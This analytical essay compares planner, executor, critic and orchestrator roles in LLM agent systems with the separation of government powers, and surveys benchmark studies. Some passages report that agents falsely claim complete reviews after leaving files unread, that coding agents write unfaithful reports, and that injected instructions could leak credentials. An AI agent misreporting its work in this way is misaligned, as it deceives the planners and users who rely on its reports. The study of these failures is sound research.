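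The executor mattered more than the planner on three of the five benchmarks, although the planner acts first and its comparison with a legislature suggests that it matters most. This is evidence about dividing work, because better planning changed a team's score without giving the planner any new power over the executor.

Jiang and colleagues then added a plan verifier, a critic that reads the plan before the executor starts. It checks whether the plan is complete, whether the executor can carry it out and whether the steps depend on each other correctly. The verifier approves the plan unless it finds a concrete defect, in which case the planner has to revise it, up to twice. Jiang and colleagues made approval the default because models asked to find faults tend to report too many. The results below are for MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of general tool use, with MiniMax-M2.7 as the executor.

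| Planner | Plan verifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | none | 69.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.1 | 74.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | none | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | 75.3% |

The best team with a verifier beat the best team without one by only 3.4 points. It cost about 4 cents a task, compared with 7 when GPT-5.4 both planned and checked, because checking a short plan takes less text than writing one. But GLM-5.1, the weaker planner of the two, made results worse when it verified GPT-5.4's plans. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a verifier is worth having only if it is a better planner than the model it checks. A court, by contrast, can restrain a parliament without being better at writing laws.

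### What the executor decides for itself

The executor's importance is less surprising given how much it does. In Jiang and colleagues' agent teams, the executor read about 200 times as much text as the planner wrote and typically cost six times as much as the planner to run. Most of that text was tool results, and the executor had to make another choice after each one.

Frameworks vary widely in how much choice they give the executor. VeriMAP's executor may use its tools "in any sequence you deem appropriate", and its planner's prompt advises against dictating the executor's internal steps. Near the other extreme, *Plan-and-Patch* (2026) describes an executor that receives a complete plan and follows its actions and arguments strictly in order.

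An executor that holds the tools can have a lot of power through its choice of how to carry out a step. For example, if the step is to free up disk space, an executor with a delete command decides whether to delete temporary files or last month's backups, since the wording permits either. The planner can word the step more narrowly, but only a limit on the delete command would make the backups safe.

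The executor also writes the reports that replanning depends on. In the loop above, the planner gets information about the world only through the log, which may contain little more than the executor's own account. In *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026), for example, the executor reports to the planner on how the work went, and the planner uses the report to decide whether and how to change the plan.

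Such accounts are often unreliable. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and checked the tool-call records to see which files each agent had read. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one assigned file completely unread. In 80.4 per cent of those incomplete runs, the agent's final response misleadingly claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed the researchers' planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

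*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24 per cent of 435 reports from real programming sessions. Both studies mainly concern final reports to users. Reports to a planner could be better or worse, though there is some reason to expect they are no better. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to hand substantial parts of a review to subagents, coverage rose, but a large majority of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. The agent that combined the subagents' findings was in much the same position as a planner reading its executors' reports.

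A planner may also misjudge an executor's confident report. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) finds that language models acting as judges tend to take an agent's assertive wording, or a long series of actions, as evidence of success. An executor could therefore steer a planner without having authority over it or intending to deceive it, because the planner moves on when the executor reports a step as done.

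Montesquieu gave the legislature a right to examine how the executive had carried out the laws. The equivalent for a planner would be access to the executor's tool calls and their results, as well as its summary. This record is easy to keep. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that logs every event of a run. The harness can add to the log but does not rewrite it, and the log survives if other components crash. Anthropic built it so that a run could recover from a crash and Claude could look up earlier events. A planner or critic could also use it to check the executor's summary, if the harness let them.

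### When the acting part is ordinary software

The same service divides an agent into two parts that at first seem to match planner and executor. Anthropic calls Claude and its harness the "brain", and the tools and sandboxes (closed-off environments where Claude can run code and edit files) the "hands". Originally everything ran in one place, and a failure there lost the whole session. Now the brain sends each hand a name and an input and gets a string back, written as `execute(name, input) → string`. The harness does not depend on which tool or sandbox handles the call. If a sandbox fails, Claude receives an error message and decides whether to try again in a new one.

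The hands carry out every action in this system but have no discretion. A hand either runs a command or fails, and it cannot check whether the command is wise or fits the plan. The brain, which may also have written the plan, makes all the choices that give an executor power, such as which file to delete. A diagram could label the brain "planner" and the hands "executor", but the hands would be closer to a tool the brain uses than to a government carrying out a parliament's laws.

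This division does usefully limit authority by keeping the access tokens for outside services away from Claude. In the original design, the code Claude wrote ran in the same place as those tokens. An attacker who slipped instructions into something Claude read could have had it reveal the tokens, then used them elsewhere. Anthropic moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach. For a code repository, the system uses the token while setting up the sandbox, so Claude can later send and fetch changes without handling it. For other tools, a separate program gets the credentials from a secure store and makes the call. Claude could still misuse the services it has access to. Ordinary permissions can protect the tokens in this way without a second agent.

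### Is a plan a law?

If the planner is a legislature, its plans should have the features of law. People usually expect a law to be general and public, to exist before the acts it governs, and to bind those who made it. Waldron's articulated governance, for example, requires rules that are general and made in advance.

Most plans are specific to a single task. "Find the first team's quarterback" gives one agent one thing to do and has no use afterwards. A statute, by contrast, applies to everyone who fits its description, including people the legislature never thought of. SWE-agent's four phases are closer to a statute because they apply to every bug, but the program's developers wrote them, and no planner in the system can amend them.

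Plans are more like laws in being made in advance, since a step exists before the executor acts on it. Replanning complicates this because VeriMAP's planner has the details of an executor's failure when it writes the next set of tests. The new tests apply only to new work, so they are not retroactive, but the planner can tailor them to one executor's record, which people would object to in a criminal code.

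The harness determines how much of the plan an executor can see. Oota and colleagues' agents could see the whole plan, while LangChain's executors see a single step. VeriMAP's printed executor prompt includes the instruction and the earlier outputs but not the tests, so the executor may find out what a test requires only by failing it. Withholding the tests can be good engineering, because an agent that knows them can write to them, but a law whose requirements people could learn only by breaking it would be close to a trap.

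The last mark, that a law binds those who made it, is the hardest for a plan to meet. A legislature may repeal its laws, but until it does, they apply to its members as they do to anyone else. A planner usually performs none of the acts that its plan describes, so the plan constrains little of what the planner does. The planner does decide when to revise and when to stop, but the limits on those decisions come from outside. VeriMAP's developers, for example, set a default limit of five rounds for its planner.

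A typical plan therefore resembles a work order. It assigns a specific job to a specific worker, and whoever issued it can change it when the worker reports back. The developer and the user set the standing rules. The developer writes the role prompts, grants the tools and sets the limits, while the user sets the goal and may forbid certain ways of reaching it. Planner and executor are both subject to these rules, so if such a system has a legislature, it is the developer and the user, who are outside the loop.

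Legislatures sometimes pass very particular measures, such as an act that authorises a single railway line, so a plan's lack of generality does not by itself show that planning differs from legislating. But a parliament that passed only such measures, addressed them all to one official and rewrote them after each of his reports would be managing that official rather than legislating.

The best objection to calling a plan a "work order" is that some plans stay fixed and set rules that others work under. The specification in Rajasekaran's system governed hours of later work by two other agents, and VeriMAP's tests apply to every attempt at a subtask until the planner replaces them. Such documents exist before the work starts, and in Rajasekaran's system the agents could read the specification that governed them. But the rules still cover only one project, and Rajasekaran's specification stayed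 fixed because the harness never had the planner revise it. An architect's drawings likewise cover one project and govern thousands of later acts by builders who may not alter them. They are binding in practice only if somebody inspects the building and can reject it.

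## What a critic can decide

Some critics can reject work, while others can only comment on it. A critic produces a comment, a score or a verdict, and the harness's code determines what happens next. Most systems use one of three arrangements. The harness may pass the output to the executor as advice, which the executor can ignore. It may treat the output as a grade and retry if the grade is too low. Or it may block an action until the critic approves it, which gives the critic a veto.

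| | Advice | Grade with retry | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the critic usually sees** | The record of an error or an attempt | A finished draft, output or program | A proposed action and the record so far |
| **When it acts** | After the event | After each attempt | Before the action takes effect |
| **Who wins a standoff** | The executor | The critic, until the attempts run out | The critic |
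| **What happens when the budget runs out** | The run ends, whether or not the executor took the advice | The harness accepts the last attempt or reports failure | The action never happens |

The effect of a critic's grade depends largely on what the harness does after the last attempt. VeriMAP stops, so work that keeps failing its tests never becomes the answer. The buddyMe harness adopts the plan anyway, so its evaluator is in a similar position to Britain's House of Lords, which can delay most bills for about a year but cannot stop them. A generator in such a harness can get a plan adopted by submitting plans until the rounds run out.

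### Three powers on the same tasks

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tried an example of each power on the same 50 tasks. The tasks came from five small worlds, in which an arm stacks blocks, a robot carries balls between rooms, trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages, an operator assigns traffic to servers, and a hospital assigns patients to beds. In each world, eight tasks had a solution and two had none. The language models read a description in plain English. Ordinary code, not a language model, judged the results, using a hidden formal model of each world to check whether every action was legal and whether the goal had been reached.

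Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and ran each configuration once per task. These models were far behind the best available when the study appeared in October 2026. The researchers chose them because the methods under test were designed for models without long built-in reasoning.

The baseline for advice and the veto was ReAct, in which one model alternates between short reasoning steps and tool calls. The agent could inspect the world or change it. An illegal action, such as picking up a block with another on top of it, ended the episode immediately. Each task had a hidden limit on calls. For solvable tasks, the limit was 20 or three times the length of the shortest solution, whichever was greater.

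The advice came from a version of *Reflexion*. After each badly formed call, a second prompt produced a short lesson, such as the correct way to name an action. The lesson stayed in the acting model's context for the rest of the episode, but the model didn't have to follow it.

The critic was a separate call to the same model and could veto the actor's proposed actions. It received the full history and the proposed action, and returned a critique and the word APPROVE or REJECT. If it rejected the action, the harness did not carry it out and sent the critic's reason back to the actor. The critic had no tools, so it could not inspect the environment. Every proposal used up one call, whether or not the critic approved it.

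| Solvable tasks completed | ReAct alone | With advice | With a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 12.5% | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.5% | 27.5% | 32.5% |

Neither addition improved on ReAct for any model. Across the four models, the version with a critic completed 31 of 160 solvable episodes and ReAct completed 37, a difference too small to show that the critic did harm. With 40 solvable tasks per model, a difference had to reach 22.5 percentage points to be significant after the study's correction for multiple comparisons, so the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

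The critic's veto barely changed how often illegal actions ended solvable episodes, which was 67 per cent of the time under ReAct and 66 per cent with the critic. Since no action could go ahead without the critic's approval, the critic must have approved the illegal action in each of the episodes that ended this way under its review. Its rejections also used up calls. With the critic, 15 per cent of solvable episodes ran out of budget, compared with 0.6 per cent under ReAct, and the average episode used 1.8 times as many tokens. GPT-4o mini avoided illegal actions in more episodes with the critic (30 per cent, up from 20), but it completed none of the tasks.

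The agents with a critic also recognised none of the unsolvable tasks, while the ReAct agents recognised five out of 40. An agent had to submit a declaration that a task was impossible, and the critic reviewed submissions as well as actions, so it may have blocked some correct declarations. The study does not report whether it did.

This harness did divide authority, because the actor could change nothing without the critic's consent. But this gave almost no protection against illegal actions, because the critic could not identify them. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend giving the veto to a sound validator, a program that checks each action against the formal model. Every illegal action would then become an error the agent might recover from, though they leave open whether it would. This remedy requires a complete formal model, which few real tasks have.

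To test the grade with retry, the study used Self-Refine on a different version of the tasks, in which the model wrote a whole plan without acting. The model then criticised and revised its own plan for up to three rounds. The critic could report only mechanical faults, such as an unknown object name, and the loop ended early if the critic found none or the plan stopped changing. Compared with a single direct call, success fell from 12.5 to 7.5 per cent for GPT-4o mini and from 25.0 to 22.5 per cent for Flash-Lite, stayed at 57.5 per cent for GPT-4o, and rose from 45.0 to 50.0 per cent for Flash. Self-Refine used about five times as many tokens as the direct call.

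A reliable grade would make retries much more valuable. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) ran agents several times on each of a set of faults in computer services. With Gemini 3 Flash, at least one run succeeded for 89 per cent of the faults, but a majority of runs succeeded for only 74 per cent. A perfect grader could find the successful run whenever there was one. Programmers can often approximate such a grader easily with a test suite, but testing a diagnosis of a live service means attempting the repair, which could make things worse.

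### Scoring plans before anyone acts

A critic can also score actions while the planner is still building a plan. *SPIRAL* (Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches through possible sequences of tool calls, using one language model in three roles. The planner proposes a next action, the simulator predicts what the tool would return, and the critic scores the action's strategic merit. Because the search uses predicted results instead of real tool calls, a bad choice at this stage has no effect outside the program.

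The harness combines the critic's score, *ρ*, with a simple measure of whether the action is valid, *R*<sub>base</sub>:

*R* = *αR*<sub>base</sub> + (1 − *α*)*ρ*

Zhang and colleagues set *α* to 0.5, which gives the two parts equal weight. The harness adds the reward *R* to the running total of every earlier step on that branch. To decide where to look next, it then picks the option with the highest value of

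*v*/*c* + *C*√(ln *c*<sub>p</sub> / *c*)

where *v* is an option's total reward, *c* is the number of visits to it, *c*<sub>p</sub> is the number of visits to the step before it, and *C* is 1.5. The first term favours options that have scored well. The second favours options that the search has rarely tried.

The critic can influence which action the search tries next, but it cannot rule an action out. Suppose two actions are both valid, with a base measure of 1, and the critic scores them 0.9 and 0.3. Their rewards are 0.95 and 0.65. After one visit to each, the formula gives 2.20 and 1.90, so the search returns to the action the critic scored higher. If that visit earns the same reward, the values become 2.06 and 2.22, and the search tries the other action. Unlike advice, the critic's score is guaranteed to have an effect, because ordinary code uses it in the formula. But Zhang and colleagues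 describe no way for the critic to reject every plan when the search ends after 50 rounds.

They tested the parts by removing them one at a time on two sets of tool-use tasks, DailyLifeAPIs and HuggingFace. To remove the critic's influence, they made all rewards uniform. The table gives overall accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| | Llama 3.3, DailyLifeAPIs | Llama 3.3, HuggingFace | Llama 4, DailyLifeAPIs | Llama 4, HuggingFace |
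|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full system** | 98.35% | 97.44% | 83.30% | 93.04% |
| **Uniform rewards** | 88.27% | 89.12% | 79.01% | 74.44% |
| **No simulator** | 92.89% | 69.48% | 80.99% | 55.28% |
| **Ordinary tree search, 50 rounds** | 86.28% | 89.44% | 80.16% | 73.44% |

With uniform rewards, the system did about as well as ordinary tree search, so most of its advantage depended on informative scores. The drop in performance was large in three of the four columns, but on DailyLifeAPIs with Llama 4 it was 4.3 points, about the size of the variation between runs. If "uniform" means what it seems to, this test also removed the validity measure, so some of the loss may not be due to the critic.

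These results look much better for a same-model critic than the veto results do, although the models and tasks differed too much for a direct comparison. One plausible reason is that SPIRAL's critic only needs to score better options higher than worse ones, and a mistaken score wastes a few rounds of search. The critic with the veto had to judge every action correctly, and a single mistaken approval ended the episode. SPIRAL's critic therefore contributes to the division of work by helping the system find a better plan, but it does not prevent the system from carrying out a bad one.

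### When a second look helps

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports that models asked to reconsider their answers without outside feedback often failed to improve them and sometimes made them worse. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have to be careful about how they test self-correction. If an experimenter uses the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, the model has no chance to spoil an answer it already has right, but a critic in ordinary use doesn't have those answers.

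The title of Huang and colleagues' paper is now too sweeping. In Jiang and colleagues' study, GLM-5.1 got better results when it checked its own plans, although GPT-5.4 did not. Training also seems to matter. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which a model's earlier errors made later ones more likely, but a model using long built-in reasoning stayed relatively stable over 100 turns. Such a model may already do some of the checking that developers used to assign to a separate critic.

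The source of the critic's evidence matters even when the model is strong. Li and colleagues prove that if a faulty run and a sound one could leave identical records, no monitor that reads only the system's own record can judge both correctly. Adding monitors that read the same record does not help. Their example is a reference in a paper's bibliography, which looks the same whether or not the cited work exists, so someone has to search the literature to find out. Rajasekaran's evaluator similarly looked beyond the record by opening the program in a browser and trying the buttons.

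Missing evidence does not fully explain why the critic with the veto failed. The worlds in that experiment were completely predictable, so once the actor had fetched the starting position and the rules, the critic could in principle have worked out the current state from the history. It still approved illegal moves in those cases, so a critic must be able to use its evidence as well as access it.

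Li and colleagues also give a formula that shows how much depends on a critic's reliability. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability at least *p*, provided all the earlier steps were right, and a check follows every *L* steps. If the work is wrong at that point, the check leads to a correction with probability at least *q*. The chance that any of *k* checks leaves an error in place is then at most

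1 − [*p*<sup>*L*</sup> + (1 − *p*<sup>*L*</sup>)*q*]<sup>*k*</sup>

They take *p* as 0.95 and *L* as 13, the longest run of steps with at least an even chance of containing no errors. A job of 100 steps then needs eight checks. The risk is at most 3.8 per cent if *q* is 0.99, and at most 89 per cent if *q* is 0.5. These numbers are illustrative, and the formula assumes that a check never spoils correct work, although Huang and colleagues found that it can.

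### How verification fails in working systems

Experiments on a single critic do not show how often verification fails in whole systems. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of such systems into 14 types. According to Li and colleagues, a language model labeled the data, which consist of 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks. Its labels agreed with human labels at 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement.

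Three of the types concern verification. In the paper's October 2025 revision, stopping too early accounted for 6.2 per cent of failures, absent or incomplete verification for 8.2 per cent, and incorrect verification for 9.1 per cent. (Earlier versions give different percentages.) These three types total 23.5 per cent, and the remaining failures arose in the design of the system or in coordination between agents. The figures are shares of failures, so they do not show how many errors the verifiers caught.

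Cemri and colleagues found that many verifiers made only superficial checks, such as whether a program compiled. Such a critic may have the power to reject work, but it never checks whether the program does what the user asked. Rajasekaran's early evaluator found real faults but then generated reasons to approve the work anyway.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) names a further kind of failure, "detection without consequence", in which the critic is right but nothing happens. A more capable critic will not help, because the system lacks a gate to enforce the verdict. The closest match in Cemri and colleagues' list is incorrect verification, where the critic reaches the wrong verdict and needs better evidence or a better model.

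Cemri and colleagues tried adding a gate of this kind. In their modified systems, only a designated reviewer could end the run, either a verifier or an agent titled chief technology officer. They still concluded that the failures they had identified needed more complex solutions.

### Is the critic a court?

Alexander Hamilton's *The Federalist 78* (1788) is the classic account of what makes a court a separate power. Hamilton called the judiciary the least dangerous branch because it commands neither the army nor the budget. It has "neither FORCE nor WILL, but merely judgment", and it depends on the executive to carry out its rulings.

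That description fits critics well. Most have no tools that change anything, and their verdicts take effect only if other software acts on them. A critic backed by a gate does have one advantage over Hamilton's judges. A president might ignore a ruling, but an executor cannot use a command that the harness withholds unless it finds a flaw in the harness.

Hamilton's judges also had protections that critics lack. He thought that nothing contributed more to judges' independence than permanent tenure, and that periodic reappointment would destroy that independence because judges would try to please whoever could reappoint them. A critic lasts for one call, and the developer can change its instructions before the next. Rajasekaran did so whenever his evaluator's verdicts differed too much from his own. The executor usually cannot change the critic's instructions, so the critic is independent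 of the agent it judges. Its dependence on the developer matters when the developer's own decisions need checking.

Courts usually decide disputes between parties. Li and colleagues mention a case in which an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer they could apply for a reduced fare after travelling. The airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible, but the tribunal rejected this argument. The two sides had opposed interests, and neither could replace the tribunal or rewrite the law it applied. In a typical agent loop, the executor submits its work and no other agent argues against it, so the critic has to both look for faults and rule on them, which combines the jobs of prosecutor and judge.

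A judge also applies law that somebody else made, but only some critics apply a standard set by others. VeriMAP's planner writes the tests before the executor starts, and in Anthropic's "outcomes" feature the developer writes the rubric. Rajasekaran's evaluator, however, helped draft the sprint contract it later enforced, and SPIRAL's critic judges "strategic merit", which leaves most of the standard to the model.

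Many critics give reasons, but for a different purpose than courts do. A court explains its decision to the losing side, to any court that hears an appeal, and to later courts with similar cases. The critic with the veto explained its rejections to the actor to help it make a better proposal, and no other body reviewed the rejections. SPIRAL's critic contributes only a number to the search.

Precedent is mostly missing too. Hamilton wanted strict rules and precedents to keep judges from deciding arbitrarily, but a critic that starts each run afresh has no record of its earlier verdicts. It may pass a piece of work in one run and fail the same work in the next. A developer could store past verdicts and supply them to later calls. *Reflexion* stores lessons, but it gives them to the actor rather than the critic.

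Finality is weak for a related reason. Once appeals are over, the losing side in a court case normally cannot bring the same case again, but an executor can often resubmit much the same work until the critic passes it or the attempts run out. The veto experiment had a partial rule against this. The critic could reject a repeated action that had already failed under the rules of the world, but had to approve one that had failed only because of a formatting mistake, once the actor had fixed it.

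Hamilton also argued that courts had a duty to void laws that contradict the constitution. Most critics have no equivalent duty. A critic that did would reject plans that exceed what the user or developer had authorised. The plan verifier in Jiang and colleagues' study checks only whether plans are complete and workable, so it could approve an unauthorised plan to delete a customer's records.

The comparison is strongest for judicial decisions that don't involve two opposing sides. When police apply for a search warrant, for example, the judge usually hears only from them. The judge compares the proposed search with a legal standard that neither the judge nor the police wrote, and if the judge refuses, the police may not lawfully carry out the search under a warrant. A critic could work similarly if it applied a fixed standard to each risky action and the harness enforced its verdict. If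 the executor could neither choose the critic nor change the standard, this would be a real separation of authority, and calling it judicial would not be absurd.

VeriMAP's executor can neither alter the tests nor approve work that fails them. *Maat* (2026) describes fixed contracts that ordinary code checks whenever one agent hands work to another. The code can check that all required fields are present and that names stay consistent across agents. It always gives the same result for the same input, whereas most judges could not guarantee that they would decide identical cases the same way.

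Code can be this consistent because these checks require so little judgment. People need courts largely because general rules do not settle every case in advance. Deciding whether an email is "harassing" or a purchase is "reasonable" takes interpretation, so a harness would have to leave it to a language model or a person. VeriMAP's mix of coded tests and model-judged criteria let many wrong answers through. Someone whose home the police searched under a warrant may also be able to challenge the search in court, while someone harmed by an action a critic approved has no standing inside the agent loop and has to complain to the company that runs it.

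Most critics are more like auditors or inspectors than judges. A critic that comments after the event is like an auditor, who examines the records and reports to people who may or may not act. Rajasekaran's evaluator is closer to a building inspector, who visits the site, tests the work against agreed requirements and returns after repairs. Unlike a judge, an inspector doesn't need a dispute between parties and doesn't set precedent, and the inspection is still useful.

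A critic that must approve each action holds a veto, as a president does over legislation or a required reviewer does over a code change. If the harness also lets the critic rewrite the action and send its version straight to the tools, the critic has what Montesquieu called the power to resolve as well as the power to reject, and someone else then needs to check its version.

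## Who assigns the work and decides when it is done

A planner, an executor and a critic cannot run themselves, and a picture with three branches of government has no obvious place for the orchestrator, the agent or code that runs them. It can hold any of these powers:

- choosing which agent acts next, and what to ask of it
- selecting what each agent sees
- counting failures
- ordering a new plan
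- declaring the work complete

These powers can cancel those of the other roles, even though using them doesn't involve doing any of the task. For example, if an orchestrator never calls the critic, the critic cannot reject any work in that run.

### Magentic-One, turn by turn

In Microsoft's Magentic-One (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, November 2024), a lead agent called the Orchestrator holds nearly all of these powers. It directs four workers. WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer reads documents, Coder writes programs and ComputerTerminal runs them. In the standard version, GPT-4o runs every agent except ComputerTerminal, which is ordinary software.

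Fourney and colleagues deliberately divided the workers by tool rather than by role. They argue that roles such as researcher and data analyst overlap, since both may need a browser. This division left no separate agents for planning and reviewing, and the Orchestrator does both.

Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, studied how this team handled a baseball question: how many at-bats did the Yankee with the most walks in the 1977 season have that year? A run goes like this:

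1. The Orchestrator fills in a task ledger. It lists the facts that the request supplies, the facts to look up, the facts to work out and some educated guesses. Here the request supplies the team and the year, the batting statistics need looking up, and a likely player might go down as a guess.
2. It reads a description of each worker and adds a plan in plain English, with a worker for each step. Nobody has to follow the plan exactly, including the Orchestrator.
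3. It fills in a progress ledger by answering five questions. Is the request fully satisfied? Is the team repeating itself? Is it making progress? Which agent should act next? What instruction should that agent get?
4. The chosen worker acts and reports back. WebSurfer, for example, turns the instruction into one browser action and returns a screenshot and a description of the page. The Orchestrator then answers the five questions again.
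5. Whenever the answers reveal a loop or a lack of progress, a stall counter goes up by one. The limit in the experiments was two. Once the count passes it, the Orchestrator reflects on what went wrong, updates the task ledger and writes a new plan. The harness clears every agent's context, and the cycle restarts.
6. The run ends when the Orchestrator considers the request satisfied, or when it reaches a limit on time or attempts. The Orchestrator then reads the full transcript and writes the final answer, or its best guess.

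The Orchestrator acts as a critic when it answers the first three questions and as a manager when it answers the last two, so it judges how well its own orders are working. This weakens the stall counter, because the limit is fixed but only the Orchestrator's answers change the count. If it keeps wrongly reporting progress, the count will never reach the limit. In Fourney and colleagues' analysis of the logs, the most common problem was agents repeating actions that did not work. One of their examples is an orchestrator that kept directing agents to try the same flawed approach.

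The team's run on the baseball question took 71 messages and ended with a wrong answer. According to the people who examined it for Epperson and colleagues, WebSurfer had misread the table of statistics, and the Orchestrator's instructions were too general and didn't say to sort the table first. Eight other people then tried to repair either this run or a similar one by rewriting messages between the agents. They made 24 edits in total, and two of the eight people got the right answer, both after changing messages near the start. The study is small, with 30 minutes of editing per person, but it suggests that later corrections often fail to override the early instructions.

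### What the Orchestrator was worth

Fourney and colleagues also replaced the Orchestrator with AutoGen's group-chat mechanism, which only picked the next speaker. This removed both ledgers, the plan, the progress checks, the loop detection and the explicit instructions to workers. They tested this version on the 165 validation questions of GAIA, a benchmark whose questions can require web browsing, reading files and writing code.

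Performance fell by 31 per cent, which must be a relative fall because the full system with GPT-4o scored only 32.33 per cent on GAIA's separate test set. If the full system did about as well on the validation questions, the system with the weaker orchestrator answered about 16 fewer of them correctly. Removing a worker reduced performance by between 21 and 39 per cent, so removing the Orchestrator's extra powers had about the same effect as removing one worker.

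The result is good evidence that an agent should plan and track progress. It cannot show which of the missing parts mattered, because they were all removed at once. It also gives no reason to assign them all to one agent, since no variant kept the planning and had a separate agent decide when the task was done. Like most of the evidence on role splits, it concerns the division of work.

Deciding when a task was complete seems to have been a weak point. The second most common problem in the logs was marking tasks complete without checking them properly. In one example, an orchestrator closed a task although nobody had verified the necessary criteria. (GPT-4o wrote and assigned these labels, so the ranking is approximate.) *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Magentic-One team trying to work out which two birthplaces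 of American presidents are farthest apart. The agents sensibly noticed that their search for coordinates had become long and repetitive, but they ended the task early when they should have changed their method, and gave a wrong answer.

The same paper introduces M1-Parallel, which runs three Magentic-One teams at once. In one version, a model reads the teams' transcripts in a separate call and writes the final answer, so no single Orchestrator decides it. On average, this version solved nine more of the 165 GAIA questions than one team did, at roughly three times the cost. Some or all of the gain may come from having three attempts to choose from. In another version, the harness accepts the first answer to arrive, so the Orchestrator that finishes first still decides the result. This version was 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast as one team and solved about as many questions.

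### When code picks the next speaker

The weaker orchestrator in that experiment came from a family of designs that let the developer decide how much to leave to a model. Microsoft's *Selector Group Chat* describes one version, in which each agent's message goes to all the others and a model picks the next speaker based on the shared conversation. The developer can supply a function that narrows the candidates or overrides the model's choice.

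AG2, a library descended from AutoGen, lets a similar function do more. The function can name the next agent or leave the choice to a model, a person, random selection or a fixed rotation. If it returns nothing, the conversation ends. A few lines of code can therefore both assign work and stop it. A developer could use them to make the critic speak after every message from the executor, whereas a model choosing speakers might never pick the critic during a run.

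In a fixed pipeline, code calls the agents in a set order, passes each one its input and stops after the last stage or at a limit. In an example in Microsoft's *autogen agentchat.teams*, two agents must count from 1 to 10, one number at a time, but the conversation ends after three messages. Although the example only demonstrates the message limit, it also shows that a limit can end a run without anyone judging the work complete.

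In Microsoft's newer library, Agent Framework, either the developer's code or a manager agent can assign the work. *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) announces stable versions of five patterns, including sequential pipelines, group chat and Magentic, a descendant of Magentic-One. In group chat, the developer writes the function that selects the next speaker, according to Chaganti in *Magentic workflows in Microsoft Agent Framework*. In Magentic, a manager agent plans, assigns work, checks progress, replans and writes the final answer. The developer chooses the team and sets limits, which in the announcement's example are ten rounds, three stalls and two resets.

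| | Magentic manager | Group chat with a model as selector | Fixed pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Next agent** | The manager | A model, within any limits set in code | Code |
| **What agents see** | A shared context that the manager maintains | Every message | Whatever code passes on |
| **Counting failures** | The manager spots them, code sets the limit | Nobody, unless the developer adds a rule | Code, if anyone |
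| **New plan** | The manager | Nobody in particular | Usually nobody |
| **Completion** | The manager, or a limit in code | A stopping rule in code | Code, after the last stage |

A developer can have the user review the manager's plan. The user approves the plan or returns it with comments, and work starts only after approval. A sample in Microsoft's documentation switches this review off, and even when it is on, it does not cover the manager's decision that the task is complete. Microsoft also warns that nobody has tested how well Magentic performs with teams other than the original one.

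### Five arrangements on the same questions

The Magentic-One experiment changed much else along with the orchestrator. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to isolate the effect of the arrangement. They used one model, Claude Opus 4.6, with the same tools and prompt template in five arrangements, and asked each arrangement for the probability of each of 100 events on Polymarket, a site where people bet on yes-or-no questions. All the events were settled after the model's training data ended, and web search was off.

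They scored forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25.

| Arrangement | Who settles the final forecast | Brier score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline of researcher, analyst and forecaster | The last stage | 0.153 | $0.36 |
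| Three independent forecasters | Code, by combining their forecasts | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator with three specialists | The orchestrator | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Debate | The agents, after two rounds | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Consensus | The agents, once they nearly agree or three rounds have passed | 0.181 | $0.10 |
| *Market price* | *The people betting* | *0.152* | |

None of the differences between arrangements was statistically significant. The smallest p-value, on the 94 events that all five forecast, was 0.075, above the 0.005 threshold after correcting for ten comparisons. Consensus looks worst, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that it would take about 500 events to test whether it is. The orchestrator and the independent forecasters differed by 0.0002 on the shared events, so detecting a difference that small would take more than a million events. Yet the orchestrator cost three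 times as much as combining three forecasts in code.

The Brier score also splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities are from actual frequencies, for example when events given 80 per cent happen only 60 per cent of the time. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. For the orchestrator, uncertainty plus calibration error minus resolution is 0.249 + 0.025 − 0.112 = 0.162.

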